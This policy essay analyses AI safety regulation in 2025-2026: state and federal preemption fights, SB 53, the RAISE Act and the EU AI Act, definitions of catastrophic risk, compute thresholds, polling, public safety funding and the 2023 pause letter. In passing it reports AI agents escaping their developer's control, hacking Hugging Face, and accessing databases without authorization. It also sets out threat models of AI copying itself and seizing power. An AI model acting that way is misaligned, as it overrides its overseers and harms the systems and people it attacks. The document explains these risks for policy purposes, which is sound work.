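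On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argued that Trump had no authority to ban state regulation of AI. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws, and EPIC replied that the commission lacked that power too.

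No court had settled the matter by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But lawsuits can have an effect without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, an older kind of law about discrimination in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based on notices to the public. The state had already been reconsidering the act, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause.

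Congress could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act much more securely. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws on developing AI models but not laws on using them. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety requirements. Trahan's office wrote that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standard. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would not have overridden those laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) is more convincing, because it found no distinction in the draft between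 federalizing a law and preempting it.

Supporters of preemption argued that one national standard would be simpler for companies and that the federal government was better placed to judge threats to national security. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. If the federal rules proved too weak, states could not have strengthened them until the three years were up. That is a serious drawback when the evidence changes within months, but it matters less if the federal law is stronger than the state laws from the start, as parts of this draft were.

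The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a narrower override. It would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Stan reported in September that the bill Thune was negotiating in the Senate would also override state laws. In November, Trahan changed course and proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, so her version is now the more likely starting point.

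### Disclosure or restraint

The state laws mainly require companies to publish and follow plans that the leading companies had already written. Williams and Freund describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The laws therefore add fairly little burden for a company like Anthropic. They require more of a company that would prefer to publish nothing, and they make it riskier for any company to lie about its safeguards.

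Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 shows the limits of SB 53. The law had been in force for less than two months, and it did not require the company to keep its promise to stop. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so the state can enforce that framework but not the policy that outsiders had been relying on.

In response to the Hugging Face hack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI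 also reportedly admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The count of 80 cases came from the attorney general's investigation. Many of them might otherwise have stayed private, because SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly and generally requires a company to report losing control of a model only if someone is killed or injured. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and answering subpoenas with little more than public material. If the accusation is true, a law that relies on companies' own reports will be least effective for the companies that most need oversight.

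Published plans can still help in such a case. Bonta argues, in part, that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments, and then broke its own internal policies. A prosecutor can more easily compare a company's published plan with what the company did if the plan is specific, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

Of the three laws, only the EU's could restrain a company against its will. It requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can order changes or remove a model from the European market. But this power is untested, and the Commission relies heavily on what companies tell it. In November, three European advocacy groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders for the means to check companies' claims about computation and test results, according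 to Uuk. With 36 evaluators, the AI Office could probably examine a few models closely, but not every new version from every developer.

The exemption for research could matter more than the number of staff. Companies now run their most capable models internally for some time before release, and the accidents of 2026 happened during that period. If the Act does not apply until a model reaches the market, it does not cover that period, even though it is the strictest of these laws. SB 53 partly covers it, since California receives regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

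## Catastrophic risk in official language and public opinion

Officials in Europe, the United States and China have written several definitions of catastrophic AI risk since 2023. All of them treat loss of human control over AI as a real possibility, which few government documents did before the 2023 surge. They differ widely on how much harm a risk must involve to count as catastrophic.

### What counts as a catastrophe

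| Text | Harm that counts | How large | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Deliberate or accidental harm from the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | "Serious, even catastrophic", with no figure | Named as "unintended issues of control" |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety | No figure | Named in the definition of the models covered |
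| EU AI Act, 2024 | Harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | A significant impact on the EU market that can spread widely, with no figure | Named only in the preamble |
| SB 53 (California), 2025 | Death, serious injury or property damage from a single incident | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Named in the definition |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended in 2026 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
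| China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, revised in 2025 | A long list, from leaked data to weapons | No figure | Named, including attempts by AI to seize control from people |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is vague, which is unsurprising because it had to suit governments as different as those of China, the United States and Saudi Arabia. One commenter in an online discussion of the text, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, noted that it did not mention an AI takeover or everyone dying, but still thought the wording slightly better than expected.

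The declaration's warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" later appeared in recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, on which negotiators reached a deal five weeks after the summit. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals do not impose duties, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles that do. The Act's binding definition of systemic risk is much broader and does not mention control. It covers risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, including harm to fundamental rights, so widespread discrimination could qualify.

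Biden's order covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk. It gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model was covered even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

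Trump revoked the order, but a very similar list is now law in California. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with one of those weapons. Acting without meaningful human oversight, it might carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that is already publicly available.

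Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a catastrophe. A single airliner crash can kill more people, and the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement had something far worse in mind. A low threshold makes sense in a law that mostly requires disclosure, since companies should look for dangers well before they could kill millions. The requirement of a single incident is a more serious limitation, because there might never be one if people gradually handed important decisions to AI systems and could not take them back.

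New York's legislature originally chose a higher threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, and kept the $1 billion figure. Its definition covered weapons and crimes committed by a model acting alone, but did not list escape from control separately. The amendments replaced this with California's version. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three states, reports that Illinois had also enacted a frontier law by October 2026.

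The Chinese framework is technical guidance from a national standards committee, so it binds companies less firmly than a statute, but its warnings about loss of control go further than those in any Western text in the table. The 2024 version describes a future risk that AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power from humans. The 2025 revision calls for guarding against a loss of control that would threaten human survival.

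These definitions seem less speculative now than when officials wrote them. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a review of SB 53 a year after it passed, points out that models have since exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits California's description of a model evading its developer's control, though it did not cause harm on the scale the law is meant to address.

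### Counting operations

Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, but a developer can calculate in advance how much computation the model's training will use. Lawmakers therefore use computation as a rough substitute for ability. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York kept the threshold from Biden's order, 10^26, which is ten times higher. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

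For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the main stage of training:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each usually a short word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to improve it.

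Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations (6 × 4.05 × 10^11 parameters × 1.56 × 10^13 tokens), which is almost four times the European threshold but less than 40% of the American one.

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A developer with 30,000 of them would reach 10^25 operations in under ten days and 10^26 in a little over three months. Only a handful of companies could afford that many chips in 2023, so lawmakers could use a threshold at either level to exempt small firms without having to define "small firm."

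### Why the thresholds age

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, through better data, model designs and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from many tests into a single scale of ability and estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, if an ability took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023, a developer could have reached it with about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. After about fifteen months, it would have taken less than 10^25, the European threshold, and by October 2026 under 5 × 10^23, about a twentieth of that threshold.

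In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training, after a model has learned to predict text. One reply pointed out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

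This matters in California because SB 53 also counts those later stages. A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under the law, however capable it is. Parts of the law would still apply to Anthropic, since training one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the law requires a public report only with each new frontier model, so Anthropic could legally release many of its models without one. The company does publish such reports, but a less open developer with equally efficient methods could keep all its models below the threshold and avoid the law altogether. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most leading models.

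The thresholds can also cover too many models, because more developers can afford any fixed amount of computation as chips improve and spending rises. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concluded from similar projections that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of models or keep raising their thresholds. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that cheaper hardware and better methods together would cut the cost of training a model of any given ability about 1,000-fold in five years.

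No single threshold solves both problems. Raising it spares regulators from examining models that have become ordinary, but exempts more of the efficient new ones. Lowering it does the reverse. A regulator could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that this would keep the number of covered models fairly steady, but it could still miss an efficient model from a company that spends little on computation.

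Measuring results instead of computation would account for efficiency more directly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A more efficient method lowers the loss, so this measure would register improvements that a count of operations would not. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

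*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using a compute threshold only to pick out models for a closer look, and updating it as the technology changed. European law follows this advice more closely than California's does. The Commission can change the threshold, designate a model below it as a systemic risk, and accept a developer's argument that a model above it is harmless. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The state published its next steps toward mandatory safety standards in November 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It should use that work to fix the definition of a frontier model, because stricter rules are of little use if they miss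 many of the best models.

### Losing "safety" and redefining "superintelligence"

As legislators wrote catastrophic risk into law, governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of AI institutes and summits. Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, though the institutes kept much of their work. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley was followed by an AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026.

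"Superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. For years, mostly people worried about catastrophe used the word. Trump's renaming order of September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), applied it to AI of every kind, so even an agency chatbot that answers questions about tax forms is now officially called super intelligence.

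Trump signed an order renaming AI "super intelligence", which Politico described as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Trump's stated reason was that the technology is "not artificial, it's super". He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it.

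Agencies have carried out the order unevenly. NASA rushed to change its communications and computer systems under pressure from its administrator, and some employees were uneasy about it (Dinner, 2026, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*). Giella found in December that some other agencies still said "AI". Some experts consider "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

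The order has had little legal effect so far. It left existing legal definitions of AI unchanged (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), though Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until the end of November, to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The damage is mainly to public debate. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, and a listener who knows the word from government announcements could reasonably think he wants to ban all AI. Bills can avoid this confusion by defining the abilities they cover. SB 53 does so without using the word "superintelligence", so a president cannot change what it covers by renaming the technology.

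### What the public thinks

The best evidence on public opinion comes from pollsters who have asked the same question for several years, because small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. It rose to 52 percent by August 2023, then was 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025.

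Public concern lasted well after politicians had lost interest. The warnings may not have caused it, since people were also trying chatbots for the first time in the same months. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44 percent of respondents worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race. By January 2023, 55 percent did. That was two months before the pause letter and four before the extinction statement, so neither can explain the increase.

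Pew's question covers every kind of worry about AI, while YouGov has asked specifically about the possibility that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about this, and in mid-2025 the figure was 43 percent. Both figures are high for an idea that few politicians had discussed before 2023, though they include people who were only somewhat concerned.

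By 2026 most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 64 percent held this view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought development was too slow. In July 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, found that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The difference between the two results is not evidence of a decline, because the YouGov poll asked voters what should happen and the AP-NORC poll asked all adults how they saw the current pace.

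People can also want a slower pace for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China, which is Trump's main argument against slowing down.

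The poll asked about each goal separately, so people could call all of them important. A harder test is whether they mention AI without prompting. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and through 2025 usually 1 percent or fewer mentioned AI or technology. They named the economy, immigration and the government far more often. A politician who read both kinds of poll in those years could conclude that voters would approve of AI regulation but would not punish anyone for failing to pass it.

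That may have begun to change in 2026. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centers had become prominent in major political races that autumn. Neither party had yet gained much from the issue. In the September poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither.

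## Public money for AI safety compared with AI investment

Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but Congress allowed the federal center that tests AI models at most $10 million for the budget year ending in September 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had £66 million in 2025/26, probably more than any similar body. Companies and governments spend far more on building and using AI, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as safety spending and how many years each figure covers.

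### What counts as safety spending

Narrowly defined, safety spending is money for testing frontier models for severe dangers, researching how to keep them under control, or supervising their developers. This leaves out general defenses against attacks that AI might make easier, such as better computer security in hospitals, because a government would want those anyway.

The British Budget of October 2026 provided £160 million for AI safety on the narrow definition and £479 million, about three times as much, on a broader one. The narrow total includes an extra £120 million for AISI. The other £40 million is for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026*. The broader total adds £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defenses that use AI, and £70 million for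 a center to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, all listed in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It also includes £24 million for computer security in public services, which Koopman reported.

The larger figure is defensible, since a laboratory that detects new pathogens early could limit the damage from one of the most feared misuses of AI, but it can't be compared with AISI's budget in earlier years. The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but these credits are not public money.

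The US total also depends on what counts as safety spending. Federal Budget IQ, a budget newsletter, quotes the congressional instructions for fiscal 2026, which gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, and its testing center, CAISI, up to $10 million. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), House members treat the $10 million as part of the $55 million. Counting all of NIST's AI work as safety therefore gives a total at least five and a half times as large as counting only CAISI's.

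On the narrow definition, these are the main public commitments since 2023:

| Recipient | Sum | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce that became AISI | £100 million | Start-up money from 2023 | Announced |
| AISI | £66 million | 2025/26 | Yearly budget |
| AISI | £240 million (£60 million a year) | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned |
| AISI | £120 million extra | Not stated | Announced October 2026 |
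| UK National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Not stated | Announced October 2026 |
| AISI's grants on risks to society | Up to £8.5 million | One-off, 2024 | Announced |
| AISI's Challenge Fund | £5 million | One-off, 2025 | Announced |
| Alignment Project, led by AISI | £15 million | One-off, 2025 | Announced, with other funders |
| Safeguarded AI, a British research program | £59 million | One program, from 2024 | Announced |
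| US testing center | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Approved by Congress |
| US testing center | $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | Requested |
| US National Science Foundation program on safe learning systems | $20 million | One-off, 2023 | Announced, partly philanthropic |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million | 2025 tender for outside help with safety testing | Offered |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Announced |

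The EU and Japan are hard to place in such a table. The AI Office's staff are European Commission employees, so most of its cost is in the Commission's general budget. Japan's institute is part of an existing technology agency, so its cost is also hard to separate.

Adding up the column of sums would be a mistake because some rows cover one year and others four or five. It would also count some money twice, since AISI probably pays for some of its grants out of its yearly budget. The Alignment Project's £15 million comes from several funders, including Canada's institute, Amazon's cloud business and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. Adding their separate contributions to the project's total would count the same money twice.

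Almost none of these figures show actual spending. The National Audit Office (2025) found that AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024-25. AISI itself may not have underspent, but the department's underspend is a reason to treat ministers' announcements as upper limits.

### Britain freezes a budget, then raises it

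The first £100 million, announced in April 2023, was a lot by the standards of the time. According to PublicTechnology (2023), the British government had spent a little over £2.5 billion on AI in the previous decade, or about £250 million a year. Not all of the £100 million was for safety, because the taskforce also had to build up Britain's own AI capability.

In October 2025 the government planned to keep AISI's budget roughly level. DSIT (2025) set out £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a 9 percent cut followed by a freeze, with inflation reducing the budget's real value. According to a footnote, the money was meant to maintain current operations. The department also warned that all its figures were a guide and might not match actual spending. Over the same four years it planned to give the Met Office, Britain's weather service, about £1.5 billion,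 roughly six times as much as AISI. AISI's share is less than half of one percent of the total in DSIT's announcement of these plans, *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*.

The Labour government kept its Conservative predecessor's institute and gave it unusually long-term funding, but saw no reason to expand it until 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the new money to growing concern after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing.

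The extra £120 million equals half of the original four-year plan. The Treasury does not say what period AISI's money covers, although the same announcement gives a yearly figure for research on jobs. If AISI spends the new money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. Over a shorter period, the annual increase would be larger, but AISI would need another settlement sooner.

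Besides its budget, AISI lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Other researchers share these machines, so adding that sum to its budget would be wrong, but a testing body renting all its computing commercially would need more money to do the same work.

Its grants are modest by comparison. The technology secretary announced a first round worth up to £8.5 million at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The £5 million Challenge Fund of 2025 offered up to £200,000 per project, Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported, so it would support at least 25 projects if fully spent. DSIT said it would give priority to work that would not happen without the grant, a sensible rule in a field where companies and philanthropies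 also pay for research. Sims reported in Security Matters magazine an initial £8.22 million for a Laboratory for AI Security Research, but the laboratory aims to strengthen Britain's cyber defenses, so it counts only under the looser definition.

### The American center's small and uncertain budget

Congress first set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024. Two years later, after the president had changed and the institute had been renamed, the limit was still $10 million. The funding lasted, but it did not grow while AI models improved enormously.

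In 2026 the administration asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The money would pay for testing models for hacking, chemical and biological dangers, but also for assessing Chinese models and promoting the worldwide adoption of American AI, so only part of it would count as safety spending under a strict definition. At the same time, the administration wanted to cut funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole from $844 million to $729 million.

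In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to write the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year until 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriations law. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire.

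The appropriation for fiscal 2027 was still unsettled in early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no specific sum for the center. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Nearly everyone had promised more money to the center, by then called CAISSI, but it had not yet received the increase.

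### A ratio with matching years

Britain offers the clearest comparison between public spending on AI safety and other public spending on AI, because two official plans cover the same four years. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030. UKRI describes this as its largest single area of investment, covering new AI methods, skills, computing and help for businesses. The government's plans list AISI's funding separately, so the two sums do not overlap.

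- AISI's plan: 4 years × £60 million = £240 million
- UKRI's plan for AI over 4 years: £1,600 million
- £1,600 million ÷ £240 million ≈ 6.7

Britain planned to spend about £6.70 on AI through UKRI for every pound it planned for AISI. If all of the extra £120 million falls within these four years, that figure drops to about £4.40.

AISI's £66 million budget is for one year, while UKRI's £1,600 million commitment covers four. Dividing the larger figure by the smaller gives about 24, which makes the gap look more than three times as large as it is. This mistake is easy to make because speeches and headlines often give the two figures without their periods.

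The ratio is only a rough guide to priorities, because UKRI's program also includes work on trustworthy AI, some of which would count as safety under a generous definition. But a second comparison gives a similar result. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that AISI's £240 million was part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, so the rest of the plan gets about £7.30 for each pound that AISI gets. The rest includes up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies and a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research.

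American figures are harder to compare. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in publicly funded science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is 500 times CAISI's $10 million for one year, but the ratio means little unless the $5 billion also covers one year.

Private investment is far larger. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together reported roughly $400 billion of capital spending for 2025, much of it on data centers and chips for AI, and they began 2026 planning to spend more than $600 billion. AISI's budget for 2025/26 was £66 million, or about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. The four companies' capital spending in 2025 was about 4,500 times that amount, and adding the American center's $10 million lowers the ratio to about 4,000. These ratios are approximate because the companies also build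 for ordinary cloud computing and the accounting years differ by three months, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

Philanthropy does little to narrow the gap between AI safety funding and AI investment. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest private funder of AI safety research, offered about $40 million for technical work in a single call in early 2025, nearly half of AISI's yearly budget. In October of that year, the OpenAI Foundation pledged far more, $25 billion for health and "AI resilience". It has not said how it will divide the money or how quickly it will spend it, so the pledge, like a minister's announcement, is a poor measure of safety spending.

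AI companies may well spend more on safety than governments do, but they do not publish comparable accounts. To do so, they would have to decide whether training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work or ordinary product development. Promises of computing power have been just as hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, and it dissolved the team within a year.

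### How much the gap matters

Some people conclude from these ratios that public capacity is negligible. Governments compete with the companies for the same few specialists and cannot match their pay. The EU's AI Office has only a few dozen evaluators, and the American center has struggled to keep a director. A public body with little money also has to rely on the industry for more than access to models. Britain's biosecurity laboratory, for example, will run on credits from two of the companies whose products created part of the danger.

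The opposite view is that testing a model and writing rules for it cost far less than building it, so nobody should expect similar budgets. AISI's record supports this. DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Even if it had spent £66 million a year on nothing but those tests for its first two and a half years, they would have cost an average of at most £5.5 million (about $7 million) per model. Altman has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

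For testing, the second view is more convincing. If the companies doubled their spending on data centers next year, AISI would not need twice the money to examine the same number of models. A better measure of a testing body is whether it can examine every important model before release, has enough time to do it properly, and can keep its experts. The American center has trouble with at least the last of these, and more money would probably help. Obernolte's difficulty in naming a figure suggests that Congress should decide what the center must do before arguing about what share of AI spending it deserves.

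The ratio is more informative about research on controlling AI. To test whether a safety method still works on a much larger model, researchers have to run that model, and often train it further, so their costs rise with the industry's. The Alignment Project's £15 million for grants for this kind of work worldwide equals about 26 minutes of the four companies' capital spending in 2025.

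## The call to pause AI development

Slower AI development would help safety researchers keep up with AI, and so would more money. In March 2023, the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause. No government imposed one and no leading company adopted one, but by September 2026 the heads of several of those companies were calling for a slowdown.

### What the signatories asked for

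Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote the letter with advice from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. By early May it had 27,565 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that was public and verifiable. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

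During the pause, companies could have kept selling their existing models and doing most other research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that the limit could apply to training runs above a set amount of computation. But the letter gave no figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so its rivals could not have known exactly where the limit was.

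### What happened instead

Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but he did not present this as compliance with the letter. Google said the same month that it was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that month called xAI, which released its first chatbot in November.

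No government imposed a moratorium. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks that spring, but for data protection reasons. Governments did more on some of the signatories' other requests. Biden's October order, for example, required companies to report large training runs and computing clusters, which the signatories had wanted governments to track.

### Why the proposal stalled

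A company that stopped training would have needed to know that its rivals had stopped too, but the signatories did not explain how anyone would check. The institute proposed measuring computation and tracking the large stocks of chips that frontier training requires. That was a reasonable start, but no agency in 2023 had the inspectors or legal powers to do it, and a limit on computation becomes less effective as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report from June 2026, is franker about the difficulty, noting that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that its chips have many other uses, and that a developer that cheats could take the lead. Anthropic also pointed out that countries have verified arms agreements, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but took decades to build the necessary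 equipment and trust.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes a moratorium, argues that even reliable detection of cheating would not be enough, because nobody could force a powerful government to comply. But the prospect of a renewed race may deter cheating even without enforcement, since a government that catches another one cheating can resume its own training. This works only if governments detect cheating quickly.

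Competition was the next obstacle. The institute thought the companies would privately welcome a pause, and that a joint promise would relieve the pressure to keep going. It also argued that six months was too short for another country to catch up. But it admitted that coordination would take longer than six months, and its argument about foreign rivals does not cover a longer pause. Worry about foreign rivals was still prominent in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Amodei's answer is to slow down without stopping. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared a speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)).

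People also disagreed about whether the danger justified stopping. The institute conceded that it might be wrong about how soon very powerful AI would arrive, but said the consequences would be profound if it was right. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to be disastrous, thinks the disagreement is itself a reason to stop. If engineers disputed whether a bridge had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapse, he argues, officials would close it at once. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his comparison.

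Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, rejects the 2023 proposal for a different reason: researchers would have had little use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to learn how to control later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is fairly convincing for technical research, but the signatories also wanted time to set up regulators and auditors, which did not depend on having better models. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026, and a head start would have helped.

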